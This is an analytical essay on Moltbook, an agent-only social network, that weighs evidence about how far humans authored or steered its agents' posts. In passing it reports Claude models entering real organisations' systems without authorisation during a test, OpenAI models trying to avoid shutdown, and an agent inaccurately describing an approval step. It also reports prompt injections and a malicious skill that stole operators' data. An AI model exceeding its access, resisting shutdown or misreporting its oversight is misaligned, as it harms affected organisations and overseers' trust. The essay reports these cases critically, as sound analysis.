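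The percentages are low partly because most of the sample had posted too little to be tested. The first test required three posts, and only 4,197 agents had that many, of which 22% failed. If the CoV test had the same minimum, about 51% of the agents it could assess were above 1.0, which is close to Li's 54.8%. The 20.1% figure is therefore roughly the same result divided by a larger number of agents, and isn't evidence that Li overestimated human influence.

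Whether an account meets the conditions also depends on circumstances that have little to do with who writes its posts. When an operator in Singapore posts by hand in the afternoon, it is the middle of the night in America, so the account avoids the first condition. The data ended on Monday 2 February, after the weekend when Moltbook became famous, so an agent that joined on the Saturday and had made its three posts by Sunday night would automatically meet the weekend condition. If it ran on a laptop that its owner closed at night, it could easily meet the others too.

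Luo and colleagues measured how evenly posts across the whole site were spread over the 24 hours of the day, and got 0.984 on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. About 27% of posts came between midnight and 8 a.m. Eastern, compared with the 33% expected from an even spread. The researchers take this as a sign that most posting was automated.

The score is less decisive than it sounds. If only 10% of posts had fallen in those eight hours and the rest had been spread evenly over the other sixteen, it would still have been about 0.95. Operators in Europe and Asia would also post during the American night, even if they all typed by hand. The figures are consistent with mostly automated posting, but also with a large international group of people using their agents during their own daytime.

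The researchers recognise that nobody can observe the true boundary between autonomous and human-controlled accounts. To avoid depending on one definition, they split the sample in half by each of 18 further measures, such as posting volume and regularity, and repeated their main analysis in every half. This sensible precaution makes their conclusion about agents and owners more reliable, but it doesn't show how many agents were controlled by humans.

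### Timing when the answer is known

Timing can be very informative when researchers already know who or what produced the activity. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models browse Wikipedia and Amazon while a script on the pages recorded each click, scroll and keypress. They trained a program to guess which model was browsing. Its best score for a single model was 96%, on a measure that combines how many of that model's sessions it found with how many of its guesses were correct. The pauses between actions were among the most useful clues.

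Because Lugoloobi and colleagues knew which model had produced every session, they could also see when the method failed. A program trained on sessions from one harness, the software that connects a model to the browser, did little better than chance on sessions from another. Adding random delays also hurt the program's performance, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of that performance.

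*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on six web agents. Claude sent requests quickly and steadily, Gemini sent them slowly but evenly, and ChatGPT's intervals between requests varied the most. The researchers concluded that timing reflects the design of the agent system more than the type of agent.

Both experiments measured pauses within a browsing session, whereas Li measured gaps of hours between posts, so their numbers can't be applied to Li's data. But the experiments show that automated agents can differ a great deal in regularity without any person interrupting them. Moltbook's agents ran on different models, computers and schedules, and their operators could change the software at any time. A cutoff of 1.0 would need testing under each of those conditions to establish its error rate.

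### What posting times can support

Posting times are good evidence of automation when posts come too fast or too regularly for a person to have made them by hand. Thousands of posts in a minute must come from software, and posts every thirty minutes around the clock for a week almost certainly do too. Timing can also link accounts. In the comment flood of 5 February, the order and spacing of the comments suggested that the four accounts behind it shared a script.

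An agent can be automated without being autonomous. When it carries out an order from its HEARTBEAT.md, it posts at its usual times, so the gaps between its posts stay regular even though a person chose the subject. The CoV also cannot detect configuration or platform scaffolding, which affect what an agent writes on its ordinary visits but not when it makes them. At best, the measure could detect puppeteering and impersonation by people who act on impulse.

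In *Manufactured Authenticity*, a study of nearly a million cryptocurrency tokens, Long and Huang (2026) interpret Li's measure more cautiously. They treat regular timing as a sign of "automation-consistent behavior" and state that their account groupings don't establish who or what operated the accounts. Under this interpretation, Li's 15.3% would be the share of tested Moltbook authors that posted as if on a schedule, and the 54.8% would be the share that posted unevenly, for reasons that can't be determined from the timestamps.

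An account's CoV is also calculated from its whole posting history, so it can't identify the origin of any one post. An operator might leave an agent alone for two weeks and dictate a single manifesto, which would barely affect the score. Another might constantly interrupt an agent with requests for spreadsheet tips, and the agent might still write about consciousness without being asked.

Li recommends controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents people have prompted. The researchers could run agents on several schedules, record every order and restart, and measure how often a given CoV leads to the wrong label. They would also need to include some agents whose operators give orders through the heartbeat file, because posting times are least likely to reveal those orders.

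## What operators say they do, and how agents come to resemble them

Operators know things about their agents' posts that timestamps don't record. In a September 2026 study, Lai and colleagues conducted eleven interviews and surveyed 53 operators. Most of those surveyed had given their agent a persona or material of their own, and nearly all had changed its setup at some point. No operator describes dictating a post in the published interview accounts, but the researchers had chosen agents that were unlikely to be run that way.

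### What the operators described

To study why some agents stay varied when most become repetitive, Lai and colleagues measured how much each agent's posts and comments differed in meaning. On their scale, identical texts score 0 and two unrelated texts by different Reddit users score about 0.89. An agent's output within a week averaged 0.49, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user, and most agents became more repetitive over time. This lends some support to @0xCygaar's complaint that an agent left to itself posts slop, although a minority of agents stayed varied for weeks.

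Operators whose agents wrote varied posts had often given them a lot of material. User E (the study identifies people only by letter) talked with his agent at length about books and personal matters, which he described as giving it "a library card". User C, an artist, supplied theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs. He advised other operators, "Feed it something that is not about AI". User A began with food affordability, a subject he knew from volunteering, and widened it to finance when he noticed that his agent was "always responding to the same stuff".

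Others had more practical aims. User K connected his agent to a system he used to analyse investments. User J wanted publicity and cared little what his agent wrote, as long as its posts earned karma and nobody flagged them as spam.

In the survey, 45% of operators had given their agent a persona, 53% had supplied material of their own, and 72% had done at least one of these. Fifty of the 53 operators surveyed had changed something about the agent's setup, and about two-thirds made changes at least once a week. The latest change was to the model's settings, tools or sources of information for 14 of the 50, and to the agent's stored context or memory for another 14. Operators of varied agents and operators of repetitive ones intervened about equally often, so what they changed seems to have mattered more than how often they changed it.

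Few of these operators configured their agents only once. Someone who adjusts an agent every week has read at least some of its posts, decided they were too dull or off topic, and changed what the next ones would be like.

The interviewers asked each operator to describe the last few times his agent had posted and what he was doing at the time. Operators could easily have mentioned giving instructions in their answers, and none appear in the published accounts, which is mild evidence that these men rarely gave any. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure direct authorship, because Moltbook doesn't record whether an operator drafted or edited a post. In several cases they had also told operators that their agent stood out for its originality, which would make it awkward to admit to writing the posts.

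The way accounts were selected also made puppeteers harder to find. Lai and colleagues wanted to study agents that ran on a schedule and weren't "driven by hand", so they kept only accounts with at least ten posts or comments, at most one gap of more than a week, and fairly regular intervals between posts or comments. Their regularity test was looser than Li's, since one long outage barely affected it, and 79% of the accounts that met the other conditions passed. A person who posted by hand every evening could have passed too. But the researchers contacted only operators whose agents had been active in at least four different weeks and were still active in the spring, which excluded anyone who dictated one manifesto in January and then stopped.

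The eleven interviewees were all men, mostly in technology jobs. The survey ran from mid-August to 1 September, more than six months after the viral week, and covered each agent's most recent month of activity. Of the 285 operators invited, 53 gave usable answers, and all of their agents were more distinctive than the typical agent. The results describe committed hobbyists in the summer of 2026 well, but provide very little evidence about who was behind the posts that Karpathy and others shared.

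### What the agents wrote about their operators

At the end of each interview, the researchers asked the operator to pass four questions to his agent, including how its human shaped its posts, and return the answers unedited. Six operators sent answers, and most of the agents described a division of labour. User J's agent wrote, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine." User E's wrote that "the shape is his, but the voice is mine", and that E did not give it topics or review its posts beforehand.

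User K's agent gave the most specific account. Each piece had to begin with a current event, followed by a historical precedent, a named philosophical idea and a question. K had corrected the order himself. He also supplied the news and had written code that discarded any draft that broke his rules, as most did. The agent chose the precedent, the title and the phrasing, and could skip a reply if it found no good comparison.

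These answers are weak evidence by themselves, and one of them was wrong. User H's agent wrote that it could not post replies on Moltbook or X without his approval, which it called "what makes my agency possible". H told the researchers that no such step existed. The agent posted and replied automatically every three hours. The agent had also written that its SOUL.md gave H the final decision, so the model may have described a general principle in the file as if it were an actual procedure.

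A language model answering such a question produces a plausible account from its files and the current conversation. It has no separate record of what caused a post. J's agent described its philosophy as "conviction" and not instructions, but that philosophy served J's marketing plan, which was to persuade other agents that they needed to hire a human for physical tasks.

### How closely agents resemble their owners

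Luo and colleagues looked for human influence without relying on anyone's account of it. They took 10,659 agents that had posted in Moltbook's first week and compared each one's posts with up to ten recent posts by its owner on X, after removing the standard messages people post to claim an agent. They measured 43 features of each side's writing, in four groups:

- topics, such as how often the writer mentions cryptocurrency or philosophy;
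- values, such as words about fairness or authority, and political leaning;
- emotion, such as the share of negative language;
- style, such as sentence length, capital letters and pronouns.

For each feature, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the owners and their agents rank in the same order on that feature and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. For 37 of the 43 features, the correlation was unlikely to be due to chance. The highest correlations were 0.174 for the use of capital letters and 0.166 for cryptocurrency. The median across all 43 was 0.067.

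These correlations are small. With a correlation of 0.174, if you picked two owners at random, the one who used more capitals would have the agent that used more capitals about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the median correlation, it would be about 52%. Ten short posts give only a rough picture of how someone writes, so the true resemblance is probably stronger. Luo and colleagues also argue that one person's style on two platforms correlates at only 0.10 to 0.15, but the work they cite for this is about how film characters adapt to each other's speech, so it isn't a good benchmark.

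A broader comparison gave a similar result. The researchers used software to score how similar in meaning each agent's posts were to its owner's. Real pairs averaged 0.288, and randomly matched pairs averaged 0.205.

An agent could come to resemble its operator in several ways without being ordered to post. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* describes an OpenClaw file called USER.md, which holds the operator's name, pronouns, time zone and notes on what they care about. The agent also has its memory files and its past conversations with the operator. Scott Alexander, for example, reported in Astral Codex Ten that he asked his agent whether its Moltbook comments were sincere. It replied that it had tied a comment about the gap between sessions to its current job, debugging files for a game modification Alexander was making. Alexander had asked the agent to take part in Moltbook,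 but the detail in its comment came from that job.

AI-Noon, the prayer-reminder agent, offered an Islamic perspective on Pith's post about switching models. It also told an agent who claimed to have a sister that Islamic law would probably recognise the relationship. Alexander thought its work had put it in "an Islamic frame of mind". Its owner may have written it an Islamic persona, but handling prayer times every day could be enough to explain the posts.

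Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use. Their main evidence is that the resemblance was just as strong among the 5,278 agents with no public bio on Moltbook. In that group, 33 of the 37 features still showed it, and the median correlation was 0.074. They also found that agent-owner pairs alike in one group of features tended to be alike in the others, which they think would be unlikely if owners had configured each trait separately.

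Neither result rules out configuration. The agent writes its bio when it registers, so a blank bio doesn't mean a blank SOUL.md, and the researchers couldn't see the private files. An owner could also create a resemblance in all four groups with one instruction, such as "write the way I do". The researchers concede that their evidence is consistent with everyday use but doesn't prove it.

Shared language may also explain part of the resemblance. The keyword lists were in English, and for most features the software deleted characters outside the basic Latin alphabet. An owner and agent who both wrote in Chinese would score near zero on most of the lists and so look alike. The owner would still be influencing the agent, but in a much less personal way.

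An agent's activity could also have influenced its owner's posts. The paper's introduction says that all the owners' posts on X came before their agents joined Moltbook, but its methods section says that the researchers took each owner's latest posts as of 7 February, whatever their date. An enthusiastic owner could have spent that week posting about what the agent was doing.

### What agents revealed about their owners

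The agents also picked up private information. Luo and colleagues had Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, read all 44,588 posts and flag those that revealed something about the owner's health, money, location, work, habits or relationships. They kept only the confident flags and left out any kind of information already in the agent's bio. By this count, 3,685 agents, or 34.6%, had revealed something private about their owners.

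Most of what agents revealed about their owners was mild. Work was the most common subject, and even a mention that the agent helped its human with Android development could count. About 27% of agents revealed something about their owner's work, 4% something about money and 1% something about health. A few posts were very personal, including a claim that courts had seized the owner's bank accounts. The researchers checked a sample of the confident flags by hand and found that 12% were mistaken. They couldn't check whether the statements were true, and a model can easily invent details about its owner.

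Nearly half of these posts were negative about the owner or mocked them, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that the owners hadn't asked for them. That isn't very convincing, since plenty of people sent agents to Moltbook for fun and might have enjoyed a post that made fun of them. The most sensitive disclosures are stronger evidence, because few people would ask for a post about their own debts or psychiatric treatment under an account that displays their X handle. If those details were true, the most likely explanation is that the owner had told the agent about them for some other purpose.

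### Whether the owners wrote the posts themselves

The resemblance would be unsurprising if the owners had typed the posts themselves. A person who writes in two places will tend to have the same interests and pronouns in both, and will reveal things about their own life. Luo and colleagues use the resemblance across all four groups of features as evidence against configuration, but hand-written posts would produce the same pattern.

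Their two tests for human-run "puppets" can't settle this, because about 60% of the agents had too few posts to assess. A more useful comparison elsewhere in the paper divides the 4,197 agents with at least three posts into two halves by how regularly they posted. The more regular half resembled their owners on 26 of the 43 features, and the less regular half on 32. Some owners in the less regular half may have been writing or ordering posts, which would explain the difference. But the more regular half still resembled their owners, even though posts typed on impulse should be rarer in that group.

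A small group of owners is also unlikely to have produced the whole effect. Half of the real agent-owner pairs had similarity scores above 0.267, well over the average for random pairs, so the typical agent was somewhat more similar to its owner than to a stranger.

The wording of the posts also suggests that a language model chose the words in most of them, though some owners probably did write their agents' posts. If owners had typed the posts themselves, their use of internet slang such as "lol" and "bruh" on X would be expected to carry over to Moltbook, but the correlation was only 0.017, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents were also much more cheerful than their owners, as language models usually are.

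That doesn't rule out orders, since an owner who told an agent to "post about Bitcoin" would also create a resemblance in topic. Such an order would be less likely to create a resemblance in pronouns or negative language. When the researchers compared only pairs that mentioned the same mix of topics, 28 of the 30 non-topic features that had shown a resemblance still did. Everyday use and configuration explain this better than a series of orders does, though a model may also imitate the style of an order.

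### Idea, wording and the decision to publish

Platformer observed that it can be impossible to tell whether a bot wrote a particular post or whether a person "exercised a heavy hand". For many posts, the answer would remain unclear even with every file and chat log. User K told his agent what to write about, in what order, and what to avoid. The model then found the historical parallel and wrote the text, so neither "human" nor "AI" describes the result well.

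It is more useful to ask who had the idea, who chose the words and who decided to publish. The table lists the answers for an example of each degree of involvement, and for everyday use, where the operator influences the agent without giving it an order or standing instructions.

| Involvement | Example | Idea | Wording | Decision to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Reece Rogers's post about an AI's fear of mortality | Rogers | Rogers | Rogers |
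| Puppeteering | The plan to "overthrow humanity" | The operator | Probably the model | The operator |
| Configuration | User K's market commentary | K's format and news, the model's parallel | The model, within K's rules | K's schedule and filters |
| Everyday use | AI-Noon's Islamic reading of Pith's post | The model, drawing on its work for its owner | The model | Probably the agent, on a routine visit |
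| Platform scaffolding | An agent's description of the morning report it prepares for its owner | Probably Moltbook's suggestion to post about helping a human | The model | Probably the agent, following Moltbook's routine |

The first row is the only one where a person deserves credit for everything. The LessWrong forum article *humans can post on moltbook* links to ready-made scripts for sending posts of this kind. An operator who gives an agent the exact text to publish deserves the same credit, since the agent only delivers it.

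In the second row, a post can be both fake and AI-written. The menacing idea in the post that the Daily Dot reported came from @KookCapitalLLC, even if the model wrote every sentence, and that idea should matter most to anyone worried about AI systems' goals.

Captain Clawd, the pirate that Alexander described in *Moltbook*, is a simpler case of configuration than User K's agent. Its operator is responsible for the pirate persona, but the model wrote the individual jokes, which the operator may never have read.

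The decision to publish is hardest to attribute in the last two rows. User E's agent wrote that it posts only when it has something to say and "not on a schedule". But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook's instructions to agents included the statement that "communities need participation to thrive" and the advice to "be the friend who shows up". A model that reads this every thirty minutes and then posts has made a kind of choice, since it could have returned the standard acknowledgement and not posted. But Moltbook wrote the encouragement, and the operator installed the routine that delivers it.

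Credit and responsibility for a post can also belong to different parties. If the post about the seized bank accounts was accurate and nobody ordered it, the owner supplied the facts but had no part in the decision to publish them. The owner did, however, connect an agent that had information about the accounts to a public forum, and OpenClaw and Moltbook made that easy to do without a review step.

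## Theater, warning or both: how commentators read the episode

Sceptics of Moltbook claimed in February 2026 that people had faked the famous posts, that the site's agents had no autonomy, and that AI agents in general pose no risk of the kind the posts seemed to show. They usually implied the last claim without stating it. Many commentators did not separate the three claims, so doubts about a few screenshots could seem to answer every worry about agents.

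### The case for theater

The best-known label, "AI theater", came from MIT Technology Review. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) recommended its article in *On Moltbook* and quoted the central passage. The magazine argued that people were directing the bots even when bots wrote the posts, which made the site "more puppetry than autonomy". This claim was much broader than the magazine's statement about the post Karpathy shared, a sentence it later corrected. Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which develops agents for businesses, told the magazine that from setup to publishing "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

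Greyling's claim about human direction holds for setup, since somebody has to install OpenClaw and connect it to a model, but not for publishing. User H, whom Lai and colleagues interviewed, let his agent post without his approval, and the Columbia researchers' agents chose which posts to comment on. Switching on the heartbeat counts as directing everything the agent did afterwards only if "direction" is defined so loosely that it also covers switching on a spam filter. That definition would make Greyling's claim true, but it wouldn't show who chose the subject of a post.

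The magazine also quoted Vijoy Pandey of Outshift, a Cisco unit that works on agents, who said the agents were pattern-matching, repeating social media behaviour from their training. It quoted Ali Sarrafi, who runs the agent company Kovant, as calling most of the content "hallucinations by design".

Pandey's pattern-matching explanation fits the evidence well. Scott Alexander's copy of Claude wrote comments much like the rest without anyone supplying the words. But this explanation is an alternative to the claim that people faked the posts. If language models readily write about consciousness and secret languages, a post on those subjects doesn't need a human author. Both explanations can be true of different posts, but pattern matching by a machine doesn't explain a post that a person typed.

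Sarrafi's description fits some posts, such as an agent's account of a conversation with its human that never took place. That agent's operator guessed that 90% of the anecdotes on Moltbook were invented, though he hadn't counted. Other posts reported things an operator could check. Willison linked to one by an agent that had noticed 552 failed login attempts on its server and then found that several of the server's services were open to the internet.

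Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) made the broadest attack in *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype*. They described agents as ordinary software pipelines and argued that readers were imagining the "emergence", meaning group behaviour that can't be explained by its parts. They mentioned research showing that apparent emergence can result from the researchers' choice of metric, but that research is probably about whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger, not how agents behave in groups. They also conceded that nobody knew how much of Moltbook came from models answering one another and how much from people driving their models directly. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that "everything about Moltbook is hype".

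Some observers also came to think the screenshots showed "just human puppeteers putting on an AI-powered show", as the Washington Post put it in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Moltbook, Reddit, and The Great AI-Bot Uprising That Wasn't*. But the Post reported that the Network Contagion Research Institute, which tracks misinformation, had traced only some of the posts hostile to humans to people.

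Several of these critics had something to sell. Greyling, Pandey and Sarrafi all work for companies that develop agents and that benefit if customers believe agents do only what people tell them. Muldowney and colleagues ended their newsletter with an advertisement for their book, *The AI Con*. These critics may still be right, but they were giving opinions, and none of them had examined who wrote the posts.

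### A spectator sport

Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University made a friendlier comparison, telling MIT Technology Review that Moltbook was like fantasy football. People set up an agent, watch it compete for attention and boast when it does well. In *Welcome to Moltbook* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Tom Bielecki, who similarly likened the site to a robot-fighting contest in which people tinker with their machines before sending them into the arena.

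The fantasy football comparison fits the hobbyists in the survey by Lai and colleagues, most of whom adjusted their agents every week. It also explains why an operator might enjoy a post that mocks them. But it undermines Greyling's claim, because a fantasy football manager picks the players and has no control over what they do on the pitch.

The comparison with a footballer and a manager fails because an OpenClaw agent can often read its user's email. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel told the AI critic Gary Marcus that such systems operate "as 'you'" and above the protections that normally keep programs apart, Fortune reported.

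Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Post he expected "a fun little drama" that would peter out after too many bots tried to sell bitcoin. He was largely right. Token claims soon swamped the ordinary posts and most agents left, though the site kept running.

### The parallel with Facebook's bots

Dhruv Batra's own work had been the subject of a similar panic. In 2017 he and other researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. The bots had no incentive to keep to normal English, so they drifted into a shorthand that looked like gibberish. According to Kahn, a line such as "i i can i i i everything else" meant the bot would take three items and leave the rest. The researchers changed the settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and the research continued, but newspapers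 reported that Facebook had shut the bots down out of fear.

Batra's parallel is mainly about the audience. He told Kahn that people keep seeing intentions in behaviour that has a reasonable mechanical explanation, and that this "tells us more about ourselves than the bots".

The Facebook and Moltbook bots had little in common. Facebook's bots developed a private shorthand, but they weren't trying to hide anything. The famous Moltbook posts were calls for secrecy written in plain English on a public website, and the agents' language was only a proposal.

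Kahn explains the difference by how the bots learned. Facebook used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and training strengthens whatever helps it reach a goal. Its bots kept using their shorthand because it helped them reach theirs. The models on Moltbook had already been trained and their internal connections no longer changed, so nothing that happened on the site could train them to prefer a private channel. They asked for one because that was a likely thing for a bot to write on a forum for bots.

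This argument is convincing but incomplete, because something an agent reads on Moltbook can still affect later sessions through its memory files. Kahn also wrote that such models get "only a tiny bit" of reinforcement learning, which was already an understatement in February 2026, when AI companies were using it heavily to improve coding and other agent work. Still, that training rewarded models for finishing tasks and did not particularly encourage them to invent a language with one another.

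Batra was, however, concerned about future agents that learn continuously by reinforcement as they interact with the world. If such agents had to cooperate, they could well develop ways of communicating that people would struggle to follow. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel reported a simple version of this in 2017, in which agents they trained to work together on tasks developed a language of their own.

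### Poor posts, capable agents

Some commentators thought the posts were mostly worthless but the agents were still important. In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, Willison repeated what he had told the New York Times, "Most of it is complete slop". He thought the bots were acting out science fiction from their training data, and knew some people might be telling them what to post. But he saw the bots as evidence that agents had become much more powerful within a few months. These judgements are compatible because agents can write poor posts and still be capable of tasks such as operating a phone remotely.

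Karpathy's follow-up took a similar line. He conceded that much of the activity was spam, scams and prompted or fake posts, but said he had never seen so many capable agents, 150,000 at the time, connected through a shared, lasting record, each with its own data, tools and instructions. He accepted that he might be overhyping what people saw that day, but not "large networks of autonomous LLM [large language model] agents in principle".

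The network was much smaller than he thought, because most of those 150,000 registered accounts had never posted. The agents that did post didn't interact much. Field cited a working paper by David Holtz of Columbia Business School, who found that more than 93% of comments received no reply. Mowshowitz added that many of the agents were copies of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5.

The last point makes Moltbook less impressive as a society but more worrying for security, because a malicious text that fools one copy will probably fool many others. Karpathy had warned of "viruses of text that spread across agents", and people were already attempting something like this. Kahn cites an analysis that found hidden prompt injections in 2.6% of posts. *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* (Cohney, 2026) describes agents that installed a malicious skill, which then stole passwords and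 data from their operators' computers. Karpathy's argument from scale is therefore stronger as a warning about security than as a claim that machines were organising themselves.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more enthusiastic. In *Import AI 443* (Clark, 2026), he described a site where agents, rather than people, drove the conversation. That claim was too strong, though he made it on 2 February, before most of the evidence about authorship was available. According to Platformer, he also predicted that agents would pay people to do tasks for them. Alexander had already found a marketplace for this, but no people or agents were using it.

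Cohney, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, thought people were probably behind the most viral posts but found the activity beneath them "a little more organic". He saw the danger in operators who find it slow to approve each command and so let agents run them without asking permission.

*MoltBook Is A Warning* (Kantrowitz, 2026) makes an argument that hardly depends on who wrote the posts. Kantrowitz accepted that the site was mostly role-play, but he took the fact that thousands of people had connected agents to it despite the known risks as a sign of how readily people will hand over control. One of his main sources, Elia Zaitsev, is chief technology officer of CrowdStrike, which sells protection against this sort of failure, so the sceptics weren't the only ones with commercial interests.

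Schneier was more concerned about readers. He called it "mostly right" to see Moltbook as a preview of a time when people can't tell what is fake online and stop trusting any of it. Moltbook's readers feared that a person was posing as a machine, the reverse of the usual suspicion. The investor Naval Ravikant mocked the site as a "Reverse Turing Test", according to Futurism.

### Real causes and real effects

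In *Moltbook*, Alexander proposed judging posts by whether they have real causes and real effects, without deciding whether agents mean what they write. Suppose an agent complains that it hates working on its human's cryptocurrency site. The complaint has a real cause if the agent is working on such a site, especially if it complains more when the project goes badly. It has a real effect if the agent, told the next day to make money, chooses something other than cryptocurrency. Alexander would then call the agent annoyed and leave it to philosophers to decide whether it feels anything.

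A performance can pass this test. Alexander imagined a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair and stays in character so faithfully that he raises a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor. By then, it makes little difference that he is playing a role.

Some Moltbook posts had real causes, including a comment that Alexander's own agent based on its debugging work, but far fewer had real effects. He found "a graveyard of abandoned projects", most of them supported only by the agent that started them. His verdict after the first weekend was "not too real yet", though he wrote that even a small strike would change his mind. Three agents had provisionally planned one for 1 March.

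At least one effect seems to have reached beyond the forum. The Crustafarian script rewrote converts' SOUL.md, which counts as a real effect by Alexander's standard, though nobody measured whether the converts worked differently afterwards.

Alexander expected the verdict to change because the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling about every five months. At that rate, a limit of four hours would rise to sixteen after ten months, and to a working month of about 170 hours after a little over two years. But an agent doesn't need to work for a month to strike on a given date. The agent or its operator could put a reminder in its HEARTBEAT.md, and anyone who saw the strike would still need to know who had written the reminder. Alexander accepted that this mattered, writing that an agent told to organise a strike would just be carrying out an order.

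### Three claims that need separate evidence

Even if people had faked every famous post, those posts would be a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of what appeared on the site. Mowshowitz thought that the more viral a post was, the more likely it was to be fake in some sense, but that most of Moltbook was real. To show that the agents had no autonomy, a critic would need evidence that people had also ordered them to write the ordinary posts, and operators have mostly described looser steering.

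Harlan Stewart helped discredit the screenshots, but he also told Field that "AI scheming is a real thing" and pointed to research in which OpenAI models tried to avoid being shut down. He objected that Moltbook was not "a very clean experiment" because operators can direct their agents with prompts. Ethan Mollick similarly called the site "mostly roleplaying by people & agents" but warned that independent agents might one day coordinate in ways that spiral out of control.

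Even if Greyling was right that every agent on Moltbook did only what someone had told it to do, agents could still be dangerous, because an agent can do harm while carrying out an instruction from someone who never intended any. Muldowney and colleagues themselves describe an agent as a pipeline in which a model's output can launch other programs, and such a pipeline can cause damage whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

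Anthropic later documented cases of this. Infosecurity Magazine reported that on 9 September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which a Claude model had entered an outside organisation's systems without authorisation during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The models broke into real systems while pursuing tasks that people had set.

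In these incidents, models took harmful actions against real organisations. That is better evidence about risk than the purge manifesto would have been even if a model had written it unprompted, since language models can easily write a villain's speech. The incidents don't vindicate the people who panicked over Moltbook, though, because they involved no secret language or campaign against humanity.

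## What research on agent-only platforms can and cannot show

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the company knew what people had told its models to do. Researchers who study Moltbook from the outside almost never know this, because they can collect millions of posts but not the instructions, persona files or human-written drafts behind them. Their conclusions about how AI agents behave therefore depend partly on an assumption about who was posting.

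### Assuming that every poster is an agent

Some researchers assume that agents wrote everything on Moltbook. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) states that agents generate the site's content, and that this part of the research therefore involves no human subjects. Reece Rogers's post is a counterexample. The assumption matters for privacy as well as accuracy, because agents often reveal details about their owners.

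*Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) similarly describes agent forums as having "little or no human authorship in the loop". It reports less gossip on Moltbook than on PTT, a Taiwanese forum. That difference may not reflect a general tendency of AI agents, because an operator who supplies an agent with theology or market news makes gossip less likely.

A third study, *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), used 485 Moltbook threads as an "all-AI" comparison for Reddit discussions and for discussions among AI personas that the researchers had set up. Moltbook comments averaged 68 words, compared with 34 for people and 36 for the personas. The two supposedly artificial groups differed from each other far more than the personas differed from people, so neither group's average can represent how AI writes in general.

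More cautious researchers limit what they claim. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), for example, warns that people may be imitating agents and that one person may control several accounts. It asks readers to treat its results as "patterns on Moltbook" and not as clean evidence about independent agents. I think this is the right default, because a claim about the site needs only accurate data, while a claim about what agents do by themselves also requires that agents wrote the posts and that nobody told them to.

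### Screenshots and site-wide statistics

How much a few human posts distort a study's results depends on how the researcher chose the sample. Suppose Moltbook has 10,000 posts and people wrote 500 of them. One in 50 of the human posts goes viral, because their writers were trying to get attention, compared with one in 1,000 of the agents' posts. That would make 10 viral posts by people and about as many by agents. A sample of viral posts would then be about half human, even though people wrote only 5% of all posts.

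The general formula is:

$$\text{human share of viral posts} = \frac{h\,v_h}{h\,v_h + (1-h)\,v_a}$$

Here *h* is the human share of all posts, and *v<sub>h</sub>* and *v<sub>a</sub>* are the chances that a human post and an agent post go viral. If people wrote 1% of posts and the two chances stayed the same, they would still have written 17% of the viral ones. Nobody has measured either chance on Moltbook, so we can't infer the human share of all posts from the viral ones.

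Screenshots are a poor sample of Moltbook posts because people select them twice, first when someone captures a post and again when others share the image. A crawl of the whole site avoids this selection.

A crawl can also mislead because a few scripts can produce most of what it collects. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 94.6% of posts from the first three and a half days had at least one comment. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covered the first month and found that 65.6% of posts had none. Token claims, which made up 57.2% of the posts in *MoltNet*, may explain much of this difference, rather than agents losing interest in one another. If none of the token claims received a comment, only about a fifth of the other posts went without one.

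### Which findings survive some human posters

Holtz studied whether Moltbook's agents were really socialising or only appeared to be, using data on 6,159 active agents, 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. The first comment on a post typically arrived within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. When one agent had replied to another, the second had also replied to the first in only about 20% of cases. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of messages, and seven templates accounted for 16.1%. Holtz says he can't verify that autonomous agents, rather than people or simple bots, wrote everything.

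We can work out how much this uncertainty matters. Let *p* be the share of all messages with some property and *h* the share that people wrote. In the worst case, every human message has the property, so the share among agents' messages is at least:

$$\frac{p-h}{1-h}$$

The table applies this to four of Holtz's findings, with two invented values for the human share.

| Finding | Share observed | Lowest share among agents if people wrote 5% | Lowest share if people wrote 30% |
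|---|---|---|---|
| Comment received no reply | 93.5% | 93.2% | 90.7% |
| Message used a word linked to identity | 68.1% | 66.4% | 54.4% |
| Message was an exact duplicate | 34.1% | 30.6% | 5.9% |
| Message contained "my human" | 9.4% | 4.6% | 0% |

Findings about common patterns hold even if people wrote many of the posts, but findings about rare patterns may not. The finding that replies are scarce, for example, would hold even if people wrote nearly a third of the comments.

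A finding can pass this test and still be unimportant. Holtz's list of identity words included "think", "feel" and "mind", so a message saying "I think the server is down" would count as identity-related. Several of the most copied messages promoted a memecoin or offered easy money, and a plain script could have posted them. If one did, the duplicates are evidence about spam, not about how language models write. Holtz suggests that "my human" emerged as a cultural norm, but Moltbook's instructions encouraged agents to post about helping their human.

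The calculation also covers only posts that people wrote themselves. Posts that people told agents to write could be far more common, and if their share were high enough, the formula would offer very little protection.

Garcia's team compared Moltbook with earlier research on human communities and found that comments on a post slow down at about the same rate as on Twitter. A ten-hour-old post gets new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. But a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit and only about six times as many on Moltbook, where upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power 0.79.

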